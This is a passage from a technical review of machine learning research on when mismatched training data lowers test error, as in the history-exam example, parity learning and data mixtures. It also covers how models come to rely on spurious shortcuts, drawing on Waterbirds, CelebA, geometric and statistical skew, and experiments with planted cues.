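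An arbitrary mismatch usually hurts. González compared many pairs of training and test distributions on the interval from −1 to 1, including uniform, Gaussian and exponential ones. The mismatched distribution gave a lower error than the matched one in 30% of the mismatched pairs with 100 training examples, 21% with 500 and 20% with 3,000. In one case worked out in detail in González's thesis, the mismatch lowered the error only from 1.0440 to 1.0429 times the noise variance.

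Deliberately chosen dual distributions did better. In simulations with 100 examples, they lowered the error by 46% when the test distribution was exponential, 21% when it was a narrow Gaussian and 0.5% when it was uniform. With existing datasets, González could only approximate the dual distribution, by giving some training examples more weight. This lowered the error on all six classification datasets, by 0.07 to 1.83 percentage points. The gains were smaller on eleven regression datasets, three of which showed none.

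### What the overlap matrix measures

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2021) derived a formula for the average test error of kernel regression when the training and test distributions differ. Kernel regression predicts the label of a new input from the labels of training inputs, using a fixed measure of similarity called a kernel. Very wide neural networks behave like kernel regression under certain conditions, so the formula also covers them in those cases.

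The kernel and the training distribution together determine a set of basic patterns, φ₁, φ₂ and so on, that add up to the function the learner wants. On the training distribution, each pattern has an average square of 1 and different patterns are uncorrelated. The learner picks up some patterns from fewer examples than others. After P examples, the part of pattern i that it has still to learn is, on average,

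vᵢ = aᵢ × κ / (Pηᵢ + κ)

Here aᵢ is the amount of pattern i in the true function, ηᵢ is larger for patterns the kernel gives more weight to, and κ reflects how strongly the learner smooths its predictions. The ηᵢ represent the learner's inductive bias, since they determine which patterns it learns first.

The overlap matrix describes how these patterns behave on the test distribution. Its entry for patterns i and j is

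Oᵢⱼ = average of φᵢ(x) × φⱼ(x) over test inputs

If training and test match, the diagonal entries are 1 and all the others are 0. A diagonal entry of 2 means that the pattern's average square is twice as large at test as in training, so failing to learn it adds more to the test error. A nonzero entry off the diagonal means that errors in two patterns tend to reinforce or cancel each other on test inputs.

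With noiseless labels, the formula is

test error = matched error + Σᵢⱼ vᵢ O′ᵢⱼ vⱼ

where O′ is the overlap matrix with a constant subtracted from its diagonal. The constant is 1 when the distributions match, which makes the sum zero. Otherwise O′ can have negative eigenvalues, and the sum is then negative if the learner's remaining errors lie mostly in the corresponding directions. Noisy labels add another term that depends on the overlap. The spring has only one pattern, and when all the training weights are 3 kg its overlap is 5/9, the factor by which the error fell.

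The matched error in this formula is the error on a test drawn from the training distribution. A negative sum therefore means that the learner has lower error on the actual test than it would on a test drawn from its training distribution. It does not show that the learner would have done worse if it had trained on the actual test distribution. Determining that requires keeping the test fixed and varying the training distribution.

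Canatar and colleagues optimised a training distribution over images of handwritten eights and nines. Every image was equally likely in the test distribution, and they adjusted the training probabilities to minimise the predicted error for 30 training examples. The adjusted distribution lowered the error for both kernel regression and neural networks with 2,000 units per layer. It favoured images close to the centre of their class, which look like typical eights and nines. The best distribution was closer to uniform for larger training sets, and one that was best for a small set could be worse than others for a large one.

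A similar reversal occurred in linear regression. The correct answer depended on 60 features, but mostly on 40 of them. With fewer than 60 examples, training data that varied only in those 40 features gave a lower error than data that varied in all 60. With more examples, it gave a higher error, because the learner could not learn how the other 20 affected the answer. A developer who compared the two kinds of data in a small trial could pick the wrong one for a large training run.

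The optimisation requires the exact test distribution and, in the digit experiment, the labels of all the images, and few developers have both. The derivation also uses the replica method from statistical physics, which is not fully rigorous, although its predictions closely matched the experiments.

### A 90/10 test and a 75/25 training set

A mismatch can help even when learning one part of the test doesn't help with the rest. In *Shift is Good*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) imagine a student preparing for an exam that is 90% European history and 10% Chinese history. The subjects are equally difficult, and studying one does not help with the other.

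Suppose the error rate on each subject is one divided by the number of examples studied. If the student studies N examples and spends a share q of them on European history, the expected error on the exam is

0.9/(qN) + 0.1/((1−q)N)

Moving a little effort from European to Chinese history raises the first term at a rate of 0.9/(q²N) and lowers the second at a rate of 0.1/((1−q)²N). The best split makes these rates equal, so q/(1−q) is the square root of 0.9/0.1, which is 3. The student should spend 75% of the effort on European history and 25% on Chinese history.

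| Share of study on European history | Error on European history | Error on Chinese history | Error on the exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.05/N | 20/N | 2.95/N |
| 90% | 1.11/N | 10/N | 2/N |
| 75% | 1.33/N | 4/N | 1.6/N |
| 50% | 2/N | 2/N | 2/N |

With the matched split, the student has studied so little Chinese history that each further example still helps a lot. Moving to 75/25 cuts the error on Chinese history by 60% and raises the error on European history by 20%, which lowers the overall error even though European history counts nine times as much. An even split loses that improvement.

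These figures match the paper's, in which the error falls from 2% to 1.6% for N = 100. The student could also reach the original score with 20% less study. More generally, if error is proportional to 1/n^α, where n is the number of examples, each component's best training share is proportional to its test share to the power 1/(α+1). With α = 1/2, error falls more slowly as examples are added, and the best split is about 81/19, which lowers the error only from 12.65% to 12.29%.

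The gain can be larger when the test data has many small components. Medvedev and colleagues consider one common component and 99 rare ones, with α = 0.28. For some sizes of the common component, the best mix needs nearly a quarter less data than the matched mix. If some components are slower to learn than others, the slowest ones make up almost all of the best mix as the total amount of data grows.

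In all these power-law cases, a better mix lowers the error by at most a constant factor, but it can help more with memorization. Suppose each component is a single fact, which the learner knows only if it has seen it in training. If the frequency of the k-th most common fact is proportional to k^(−1.5), and there are at least about as many facts as training examples, the error falls as N^(−1/3) with matched data and as N^(−1/2) with the best mix. With the best mix, halving the error therefore takes four times as much data instead of eight. Matched data is inefficient because most of it repeats common facts. The best mix spreads its examples more evenly over the moderately common facts and leaves out the rarest ones, so it is not always right to favour rare material.

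*Shift is Good* also proves a theorem that covers any learning algorithm and any test with three or more components, provided that training on one component doesn't affect the error on the others. As long as more data changes the error on at least one component, then for almost every set of test proportions, some other training mix beats the one that matches the test. The exceptions, such as equal shares of identical components, would have zero probability if one picked the proportions at random. The theorem doesn't show how to find the better mix or how large the gain is, and the gain may be negligible.

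Real problems often require several skills at once. To test whether the same idea applies to them, Medvedev and colleagues invented 100,000 skills, each of which uses an arbitrary table to turn one digit into another. Test problems applied a chain of 10 to 50 skills to a digit, and some skills were much more common than others. The researchers trained one language model with about 50 million parameters on problems like those in the test, and another on a mix of 70% such problems and 30% short drills, each practising a single skill chosen uniformly from the full list. On chains of 10 skills, the model trained with drills reached an error of 6.5% after 1.7 billion tokens (the units of text that a language model reads), while the model trained without them needed 4.1 billion. The reduction in tokens was similar on longer chains. The drills differ from the test problems in length as well as in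 skill frequency, so the experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from the change in frequencies.

### When the obstacle is computation

The learner in these cases needs less data because the data is more informative. Medvedev, Attias and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning*, argue that in deep learning the main benefit of a mismatch is often that it reduces computing time. A modest number of examples from the test distribution may contain enough information to identify the right rule, but finding that rule may take far too long. Training on examples from a different distribution can make the rule easy to find.

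Their main example is the parity function, which works like a lamp with 50 switches, 25 of which are connected to it. Flipping a connected switch always changes whether the lamp is on, and flipping any other switch does nothing. The learner trains on random settings of the switches, each labelled with whether the lamp is on, and has to predict the label for new random settings.

There are about 126 trillion ways to choose 25 switches out of 50. Each random example rules out about half of the wrong choices, so 60 correct examples would almost certainly leave only the right one. But examining switches one at a time does not help to find it, because the lamp is on half of the time whether a given switch is up or down, even if that switch is connected. Elementary algebra still finds the answer quickly if all the labels are correct, but researchers widely believe that no efficient method exists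 for large numbers of switches when some labels are wrong.

Now suppose each switch in the training data is up 98% of the time. In about 37% of examples, exactly one switch is down. If that switch is connected, the lamp is in the opposite state from when all the switches are up; otherwise it is in the same state. Each such example tests one switch, and averaging over many of them overcomes the wrong labels. The learner only has to measure each switch's correlation with the lamp and select the switches with the larger correlations.

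Medvedev and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can learn any parity from a training distribution in which half the examples have biased switches and half have uniformly random ones. With d switches, and for a fixed error and rate of wrong labels, the algorithm needs on the order of d² log d examples and d³ log d time. The same training distribution works for every set of connected switches and every test distribution, so one can construct the data without knowing which switches are connected.

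They also trained an ordinary neural network with 1,024 hidden units on the 50-switch problem, with up to 5% of the training labels wrong, and tested it on uniformly random switches. After a million training steps, the network had learned the function when half of its training data was biased and half was uniform, but not when all of it was uniform. Training on biased data alone did not give good test results either.

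The result becomes too easy to achieve if the training distribution may depend on the target function. Someone who already knows that function could encode it in how often each training input occurs, and a specially built network could decode it while ignoring the labels. Medvedev and colleagues prove that every function with a reasonably small circuit could be learned efficiently this way, but they call this a form of "cheating". It is an open question whether a standard network could learn all such functions from some well-chosen distribution.

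Medvedev and colleagues show that, without that loophole, if the training distribution may be chosen at random, a learner can do essentially what it could do by requesting labels for a list of inputs fixed in advance. This makes several other apparently hard classes learnable, including small decision trees. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, some functions with small circuits are hard to learn even if the learner may choose each input after seeing the labels of the previous ones, so no training distribution chosen without knowledge of the function can make them easy to learn.

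### A mismatch that even the best efficient learner needs

Pérez-Guijarro (2025), in *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing*, objects that earlier work, such as that of González and Abu-Mostafa and Canatar and colleagues, kept the learning method fixed, so a mismatch might have helped only by making up for a poor learner. Pérez-Guijarro instead allows the best efficient learner for each training distribution, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the input length and the required precision. If one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, then some classes of functions are efficiently learnable from one training distribution but not from the test distribution. Much of cryptography relies on the assumption that one-way functions exist.

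The proof begins with a family of pseudorandom functions, which cryptographers can build from any one-way function. Each function has a secret n-bit key. Anyone with the key can quickly compute the function's value for any n-bit input. Without the key, no efficient procedure can tell the function from one whose values came from independent coin tosses.

Suppose the training and test inputs are both drawn uniformly at random. If the labels were coin tosses, the training examples would reveal nothing about the labels of other inputs. An efficient learner can see only a negligible fraction of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, so its accuracy would be about 50%. Its accuracy must also be about 50% on the pseudorandom functions. If it were noticeably higher, we could distinguish them from random functions by running the learner and checking its accuracy, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom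 function.

Next, Pérez-Guijarro changes each function on n special inputs, so that the correct label for the first is the first bit of the key, the label for the second is the second bit, and so on. A learner that trains only on the special inputs soon sees all of them. It then knows the key and can compute the function everywhere.

The change does not help a learner that trains on the test distribution, because its training data will almost never include a special input. For n = 100, the probability that a random input is special is about 8 in 10²⁹. No efficient learner can collect enough examples for the change to matter, so its accuracy stays at about 50%.

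The labelling rule is the same in training and testing, and every label is correct. But the two sets of inputs have almost nothing in common, so an input-based measure of train-test similarity would give the useful training data nearly the worst possible score.

The effect depends on the limit on computing time. A learner with unlimited time could try all the keys, of which there are at most 2ⁿ. Each random test example has at least a 1% chance of ruling out a key that mislabels more than 1% of test inputs. For n = 100, about 7,200 examples from the test distribution are enough to rule out all such keys with 95% confidence, leaving only keys with an error of 1% or less. However, at a billion keys per second, the search would take about 40 trillion years. Unlimited time makes the class learnable from matched data, but it does not remove smaller gains from a mismatch, such as the 20% in the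 history exam, because this definition of learnability ignores constant factors.

Pérez-Guijarro also proves a version of the theorem in which the message is encoded in how often inputs appear rather than in their labels. A training input that stands for a 1 appears twice as often as one that stands for a 0, so the learner can recover the message by counting. Pérez-Guijarro concedes that this "may appear somewhat artificial" because no efficient procedure could generate such data. The version with special inputs avoids that objection, since sampling from a short list is easy. But it still relies on a few examples that are far more informative than the rest, and Pérez-Guijarro leaves open whether more natural examples exist. Parity is a more natural candidate, though its hardness depends on a different assumption.

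### When a mixture learns faster

Developers of language models usually have some text from the domain they care about and can add text from elsewhere, so they rarely choose between matched and mismatched data. In *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) study when the added text changes the scaling law, the rate at which error falls as the amount of data grows.

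They study regression with a target dataset and an auxiliary one. Both follow the same labelling rule, but their inputs vary along many directions to different degrees. In the target data, the variance along the k-th direction is k^(−α₁), and in the auxiliary data it is k^(−α₂). If δ = α₁ − α₂ is positive, the auxiliary data varies more along the directions in which target inputs hardly vary. There are n target examples and n^γ auxiliary ones. For the best possible learner, the test error on target data is of the order of the smallest value, over all m, of

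m^(−2s) + Σⱼ₌₁…ₘ 1/(n + n^γ j^δ)

The learner estimates the first m directions and ignores the rest. The first term is the error from ignoring them, and s is larger when the true rule depends less on the minor directions. The sum is the error from estimating the first m directions from noisy data. Each auxiliary example gives as much information about direction j as j^δ target examples, so auxiliary data can provide most of the information about the minor directions even when there is much less of it than target data.

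Combining the datasets gives a faster rate than either alone only if δ is greater than 1 and γ lies between 1 − δ/(1+2s) and 1. With invented values of s = 1.5 and δ = 2, that range is from 0.5 to 1. The table gives the power of n by which the error falls, so a larger number is better:

| Growth of auxiliary data (γ) | Target data only | Auxiliary data only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
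| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

In the top row there is too little auxiliary data to change the rate, and in the bottom row there is so much that the target data no longer matters. In the middle row, there are about 63,000 auxiliary examples for a million target examples. Ignoring constant factors, the error is about 32 in a million with the target data alone, 16 in a million with the auxiliary data alone and 4 in a million with both.

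With equal amounts of data, the auxiliary examples alone give a faster rate than the target examples whenever δ is positive. Wu and colleagues identify this as a positive distribution shift. However, it is easy to obtain in their model because the auxiliary inputs vary as much as the target inputs along the first direction and more along every other direction, while the label noise stays of the same order, so the auxiliary examples provide a stronger signal. A real auxiliary dataset is likely to be more informative than the target data about some things and less informative about others.

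Wu and colleagues then trained a language model with 81.5 million parameters on text from SlimPajama, a public collection. The target data was text from the question-and-answer network StackExchange, and the auxiliary data was a fixed mixture of the collection's six other domains. They increased the target data from about 4 million to 21 million tokens and scaled the auxiliary data in proportion to various powers of that amount. With a power of 1.25, the error on StackExchange text fell faster when the model was trained on both datasets than on either alone. With powers of 0.75 and 1.75, the rate did not noticeably improve.

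Tokens that are rare on StackExchange were relatively more common in the auxiliary text, which corresponds to a positive δ. When the two datasets had very similar token frequencies, mixing did not improve the rate. These results fit the idea that auxiliary data helps most when it covers what the target data lacks and is added in a moderate amount. They do not confirm the formula, in which the useful powers are all below 1. The model was also small, and the data sizes spanned only a fivefold range, which is narrow for measuring a rate.

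### One labelling rule and no shortcuts

A training distribution that is best for one test distribution may be poor for another. Guerra, Nelsen and Yang (2025), in *Learning Where to Learn*, therefore choose training data for a family of test distributions. One of their applications is electrical impedance tomography, which reconstructs the inside of an object from the currents that voltages at its boundary produce. The experimenter chooses the voltage patterns for training, and models trained on four different distributions of patterns produced clearly different reconstructions.

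Guerra and colleagues give an upper bound on the average error over a family of test distributions: the error on the training distribution plus a penalty for its average distance from the test distributions. One of their algorithms chooses training data to minimise this bound. Another adjusts the training distribution, refits the model, measures the average test error, and repeats. Both gave lower errors than training on a fixed distribution. The average error over a family equals the error on a single mixture of all its members, so it can be low even when the error on a rare member is high.

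Their method, like most of the theorems that favour a mismatch, assumes that training and test data share one labelling rule. The earlier example with an 85% core feature and a 95% spurious feature violates this assumption. When the two features disagree, the more likely label depends on how reliable the spurious feature is, so the labelling rule changes when that reliability changes.

The cows and camels example does meet the condition, because it is a case of covariate shift. If 90% of the test cows stand on grass and 10% on sand, then by the same reasoning as in the history exam, more than 10% of the training cows should be on sand. But that reasoning assumes that training on one component doesn't affect performance on the other. Photographs of cows on grass can teach a model to look for green, which makes it worse at recognising cows on sand. The error on the rare group then depends on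 the balance between the groups as well as the number of rare examples, so there is no reason to expect 75/25 to be the best split.

All these methods also judge training data by its effect on a specified test or family of tests. If the test consists of X-rays from the three hospitals where the position of a metal token helps to predict pneumonia, nothing in a search for the best training distribution would discourage the model from using the token. The search could even favour the images in which the token is easiest to see.

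## Experiments that plant a shortcut in the training data

X-rays from different hospitals differ in their patients and machines as well as in the metal token, so it is hard to tell how much of a model's failure at a new hospital comes from the token. To measure a shortcut's effect, researchers therefore often plant one. They choose a cue, such as a coloured square at the edge of an image, and decide how often it agrees with the label in the training data. They then test the model on data where the cue is missing or misleading. If two training sets differ only in how well the cue predicts the label, any consistent difference between the resulting models comes from the cue.

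Many of these tests reverse the cue completely. If there are two equally common labels, a model that follows the cue scores close to 0% on such a test, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

Two image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, recur in this work. Researchers made Waterbirds by combining photographs of birds with new backgrounds, so that 95% of the waterbirds in the training data have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have land. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the usual task is to recognise blond hair. Its shortcut occurs naturally, since most of the blond people in it are women and gender therefore predicts hair colour. Blond men are the rarest group.

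### Why larger models can rely more on the shortcut

By 2020, researchers knew that a model often does better on average if it is much larger than it needs to be to fit its training data. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found that the extra size can harm the groups in which the shortcut misleads. They trained models of many sizes and gave rare groups more weight, so that every combination of label and spurious feature counted equally. Besides the two image datasets, they used artificial data in which 90% of 3,000 training examples followed the shortcut. The table gives the error on the worst group:

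| Dataset | Best small model | Large models with no training errors |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| Artificial data | 28.5% | about 55% |

The large models had a lower average test error on all three datasets, so a developer who looked only at the average would have chosen them.

Sagawa and colleagues explain the result by memorization. When a large model's general rule gets a training example wrong, the model can use the example's random peculiarities to fit it without changing its predictions for other examples. In the earlier 85/95 example, the spurious feature is wrong in 500 of the 10,000 training examples and the core feature in 1,500, so a model that follows the spurious feature has a third as many examples to memorize. A small model can't memorize them, and the extra weight on the rare groups makes errors there add more to the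 loss, so it does better with the core feature.

The results on artificial data fit this account. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the spurious feature with noise, or made the groups equal in size, the large models had the lowest worst-group error. They did worse than small models only when the spurious feature was at least as informative as the core one. The researchers also proved that, among simplified linear models, a large enough one can have a worst-group error of at least two thirds where a small one stays below a quarter. The proof covers only extreme cases, in which at most one training example in 2,001 contradicts the shortcut.

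One remedy is to discard training data at random until all the groups have the same size, which leaves 3.4% of the CelebA training data and 4.6% of Waterbirds. In the remaining data, the spurious feature predicts the wrong label for half the examples, so a model that relied on it would have to memorize that half. On CelebA, a large model trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%, compared with 25.6% and 11.3% for the best small model trained on all the data. Giving rare examples more weight doesn't help a large model in the same way, because the model can memorize those examples and fit them perfectly whatever their weight.

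Sagawa and colleagues noted that without the extra weight on rare groups, worst-group error was high for small and large models alike. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) later studied training without that weight across many settings, and found that larger models did as well as or better than smaller ones on the worst group. The improvement was clearest for models pretrained on other data. So larger models are not generally more prone to shortcuts, but they can keep relying on a shortcut under reweighting that would push a small model away from it.

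### Geometric skew

The memorization account works only if the core feature is noisy, because a model that used a core feature that was always right would have nothing to memorize. But models also rely on backgrounds when an animal's shape is enough to identify it. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) aims to explain this using tasks that should be easy. In these tasks, the core feature predicts the label perfectly and its distribution never changes. The spurious feature takes only two values in training and is independent of the core feature given the label.

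The analysis starts from the max-margin classifier. Among the linear rules that give every training example a score of at least 1 in the direction of its correct label, this is the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, makes repeated small adjustments that reduce the training loss. Under some conditions, it approaches the max-margin classifier if it runs for long enough.

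A small invented example shows how such a rule comes to use the background. A model scores photographs, with positive scores for cows and negative ones for camels. A cow's shape has the value 3 if the photograph is clear and 1 if it is unclear. Grass has the value 1 and sand −1. For camels, the shape values are negative. Most animals stand on their usual background, and some of those photographs are unclear. The few animals on the wrong background all happen to be in clear photographs. The scores for cows are:

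| Training photographs of cows | Shape weight 1, background weight 0 | Both weights ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, on grass | 3 | 2 |
| Unclear, on grass | 1 | 1 |
| Clear, on sand | 3 | 1 |

Both rules reach the required score everywhere. The sum of squared weights is 1 for the rule that uses shape alone and ½ for the rule that uses both features, so the max-margin classifier uses both. At test, an unclear cow on sand gets a score of ½ − ½ = 0, and the classifier labels a slightly less clear one a camel.

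Nagarajan and colleagues call this imbalance geometric skew. A classifier that uses only the core feature needs much smaller weights to fit the minority examples than to fit all the examples. This skew arises easily because a larger group is likely to contain more difficult examples. When they fitted a linear classifier to handwritten digits, the weights it needed grew with the number of training examples. In the cow example, a single unclear photograph of a cow on sand would remove the skew, because the smallest weights that fit all the data would then use shape alone.

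Their theorem makes the dependence explicit. Let κ be the size of the weights needed for the minority alone, divided by the size needed for all the data, in both cases with only the core feature. If the spurious feature takes the values 1 and −1, the weight on it satisfies

1 − 2√κ ≤ spurious weight ≤ 1/κ − 1

If κ is 0.01, the spurious weight is at least 0.8, and reversing the cue lowers an example's score by at least 1.6, which is enough to turn a score of 1 into a wrong answer. If κ is 1, the spurious weight cannot be positive.

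Nagarajan and colleagues trained a max-margin classifier to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, adding a two-valued feature as a cue. As they raised the cue's agreement with the label in training from 50% to 100%, accuracy fell steadily on a test with the cue reversed. They also trained a ResNet, a common type of image network, on small photographs of ten kinds of object, adding a line whose colour correlated with the object's class. The network's accuracy fell by about 10% or more when the correlation changed.

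In another experiment, the model had to tell cats from dogs, and image colour was not correlated with the label. Most training images were bluish and a few were greenish. When every test image was greenish, accuracy fell by at least about 20%. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute the drop to a correlation that no viewer would notice between the label and one component of the difference between two colour channels. Checking how often a cue occurs with each label can therefore miss its effect on what the model learns.

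### Statistical skew

A model can rely on a shortcut even where the max-margin classifier would not. Suppose every photograph is equally clear, with a shape value of 1 for cows and −1 for camels, and 90% of the animals stand on their usual background. The smallest weights that fit this data use shape alone. But gradient descent starts with both weights at zero, so every example has the same influence on the first step, which raises the shape weight in proportion to 1 and the background weight in proportion to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

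Later steps correct this slowly because, as the score on an example rises, its training loss shrinks and so do the adjustments. Under the exponential loss that Nagarajan and colleagues analyse, the background weight in this example levels off at ½ log(0.9/0.1), or 1.10, while the shape weight keeps growing roughly as the logarithm of training time. The background weight is about 17% of the shape weight after 1,000 units of time and still 8% after a million. The model classifies all four combinations of animal and background correctly, but it will fail if the shape is faint enough or the background vivid enough.

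Statistical skew comes from how many examples support the cue. To separate it from geometric skew, Nagarajan and colleagues made two versions of each image, one whose cue agreed with the label and one whose cue disagreed. They trained one network on this balanced set and another after duplicating the agreeing images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplication adds no new difficult examples, so the max-margin classifier stays the same. Even so, the network trained on the duplicates relied more on the cue, for both handwritten digits and photographs.

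Recent theory has added a cause that needs neither a max-margin classifier nor an unfinished training run. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, study linear networks trained to minimise squared error on data that falls into clusters. If the cluster centres are at right angles to each other, the finished network gives the direction of each cluster a weight of

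πm / (v + πm²)

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from zero, and v is the average variance within clusters. With m = 1 and no variance, every cluster gets a weight of 1, however rare it is. With v = 1, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.31 and one with 5% gets 0.05. The spread of the data within clusters thus leads the best linear rule to favour common patterns. A penalty that discourages large margins doesn't change this balance.

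Lim and colleagues also show that the network learns the directions of large clusters faster. In a pretrained ResNet on Waterbirds and CelebA, the directions the network learns fastest matched the shortcut labels better than the correct labels. They chose those shortcut labels by inspecting the model's test predictions, so the experiment is more a consistency check than an independent test.

### How much evidence a shortcut can withstand

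In the cow example, both features are equally easy to read from the image. Language researchers were puzzled by a case where the features differ in how easy they are to read. A simple classifier can recover who did what to whom from the representations of BERT, an early pretrained language model, with over 90% accuracy. But after further training, BERT used the word-overlap shortcut that Joshi and colleagues tested for, and classified "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying that the judge followed the lawyer. It did this even though a tenth of the training examples with this kind of overlap contradicted the shortcut.

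Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* that two quantities predict which feature a model will use. The first is how easily a classifier can extract the core feature from the model's representation, compared with the spurious feature. They measured ease of extraction by the number of bits needed to transmit a feature's values given the representation, which is low if a classifier learns the feature quickly and accurately. The second is the share of training examples that contain the spurious feature without the core one, which they treated as evidence against the shortcut.

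The first experiments trained a small network to classify sequences of ten numbers, using 200,000 training examples. The spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2, and the core feature varied in difficulty. When the core feature was the presence of the number 1, the network made no errors once 0.1% of its training examples contradicted the shortcut. When the core feature was whether the first and last numbers were equal, the network kept making errors even when a large share of the examples contradicted the shortcut. This core feature took roughly a thousand times as many bits as the spurious one.

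In the main experiment, models had to recognise the grammatical sentences in each of 20 English datasets. A core feature might be whether the verb agreed with its subject, and a spurious one whether the sentence began with a word such as "often". Lovering and colleagues varied the share of counterexamples from 0% to 50% and recorded the lowest share at which each model became almost perfect. The easier the core feature was to extract, relative to the spurious one, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, another pretrained language model, and was weakest for GPT-2, at −0.50. When the core feature was clearly easier to extract, models used it even if the two features always occurred together in training.

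Pretraining that makes the core feature easy to extract gives the model an inductive bias, and the same shortcut in later data then does less damage. However, Lovering and colleagues compared existing features that differed in how hard they were to extract and did not vary the difficulty of any one feature, so they do not claim that extractability is the cause.

### Rules and exemplars

Even if two features are equally easy to learn, a learner can use one or both. Psychologists distinguish people who generalize by a rule, based on as few features as they need, from people who compare a new item with remembered examples on every feature. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022) adapted this distinction to machine learning in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*.

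Suppose a learner sorts objects into two invented categories, "dax" and "fep", where colour is the core feature and shape is the spurious one. It learns from one of three training sets and then has to classify a green circle, which is a dax.

| Condition | Training examples of "dax" | Training examples of "fep" |
|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Green diamonds | Purple circles |
| Zero shot | Green diamonds | Purple diamonds |
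| Partial exposure | Green diamonds | Purple diamonds and purple circles |

The cue conflict condition is the same as the blocks problem, so the learner's answer shows which feature it prefers. In the zero-shot condition, all the training objects are diamonds, so the circle is new and both kinds of learner should classify it by colour.

Rule-based and exemplar-based learners respond differently under partial exposure, where the training data includes feps of both shapes. A rule-based learner ignores shape and labels the green circle "dax". An exemplar-based learner has no clear preference, because the green circle shares its colour with the daxes and its shape with some of the feps. The drop in accuracy from zero shot to partial exposure therefore measures how much a learner relies on exemplars.

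Dasgupta and colleagues tested this on film reviews, with sentiment as the core feature and the presence of the word "film" as the spurious one. They chose that word because it appears in about half the reviews, whether good or bad, and then selected training reviews to create each condition. A small language network scored 19.7% under cue conflict, so it relied much more on the word than on the sentiment. It scored 84% in the zero-shot condition and only 30.1% with partial exposure.

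Unlike the zero-shot network's training data, the partly exposed network's contained the word "film", so it was closer to the test data by any measure that counts words. The partly exposed network still did much worse, because "film" had appeared in its training data with only one sentiment, and that association was misleading at test.

The same thing happened with blond men in CelebA when the training data contained none. A model trained to recognise men scored 60.2% on this group if its training data included blond women, and 75.1% if the researchers discarded them. For a model trained to recognise blond hair, discarding the men with other hair colours raised accuracy from 49.8% to 68.2%. The discarded examples had correct labels, and a rule based on the core feature would have fitted them, but including them left the spurious feature (hair colour in the first task, gender in the second)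 correlated with the label. These networks did not behave like learners that prefer rules with few features, which would be closer to the conditions of the sparsity theorem.

Dasgupta and colleagues also argue that the strength of a correlation does not determine how a model will generalize. Shape and colour have a correlation of 0.58 under partial exposure, but models trained on other datasets they built with the same correlation did almost as well as in the zero-shot condition. One of those datasets contained the test combination in a quarter of the examples of its class, while the partial-exposure set contained none, so direct practice could explain much of that improvement. The comparison still shows that a dataset's correlation coefficient is not enough to predict how a model will generalize, because two datasets can have the same coefficient even when only one of them is missing a combination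 entirely.

### The same cue with a different meaning

These tests mostly contain the cue. A test can also leave it out or replace it with an unfamiliar one. Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2023) compared these possibilities in *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues*. They put a coloured square on every training image, with one colour for each of two classes. The colour matched the class in 52% to 80% of the images. Earlier benchmarks mostly used 80% or more.

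They trained networks from scratch on nine tasks, such as telling vehicles from vegetables and fruit, with 2,400 training images each. They also tested each network on new kinds of object from the same two classes, which they call a diversity shift. For each test, they measured how steeply performance changed as the cue became more reliable in training. The table gives the size of the slope, whatever its direction:

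| Squares in the test images | Familiar kinds of object | New kinds of object |
|---|---|---|
| Same colours, same meaning | 1.17 | 0.98 |
| Same colours, different meaning | 1.22 | 1.10 |
| None | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| New colours | 0.14 | 0.08 |

Making the cue more reliable in training raised performance when the colours meant the same thing in testing as in training, and lowered it by a similar amount when they did not. The cue's reliability made little difference when the squares were absent or had new colours. The networks had also learned the core features, and used them when the familiar cue was missing.

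A planted patch in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) had a similar effect. The researchers added it to a varying share of the dog pictures in a training set. As the share rose, models soon mistook ships with the patch for dogs, but they still recognised dogs without it until almost all the training dogs had it. Training on skewed data can still weaken core features. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compared networks trained on skewed and clean data, and found that early layers contributed to the shortcut mostly by encoding the spurious feature, and later layers mostly by losing the core feature.

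Two out-of-distribution tests can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. The model will look robust on a test set from a new source that lacks the cue. A test set in which the same coloured squares have a different meaning will expose the shortcut, even though it looks much more like the training data. The slopes were slightly smaller when the objects were unfamiliar, although Bissoto and colleagues had expected models to rely more on the squares in that case.

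Even a weak cue affected the networks, when the colour matched the class only slightly more often than chance. By the log-odds calculation used earlier, a cue that is right 52% of the time adds 0.08 to the evidence, compared with 1.39 for one that is right 80% of the time. A weak cue should therefore change the answer only when the other evidence is nearly balanced. But real images can contain many weak cues at once, and nobody can annotate and balance them all.

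The pattern was similar for skin cancer images with planted squares. Bissoto and colleagues also examined real artefacts, such as rulers and dark corners. Performance fell when a test set reversed the artefacts' relation to the diagnosis, but stayed stable on images from other sources. Those images also came from different patients and cameras, so this comparison isolates the artefacts' effect less well.

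### When a stronger shortcut helps

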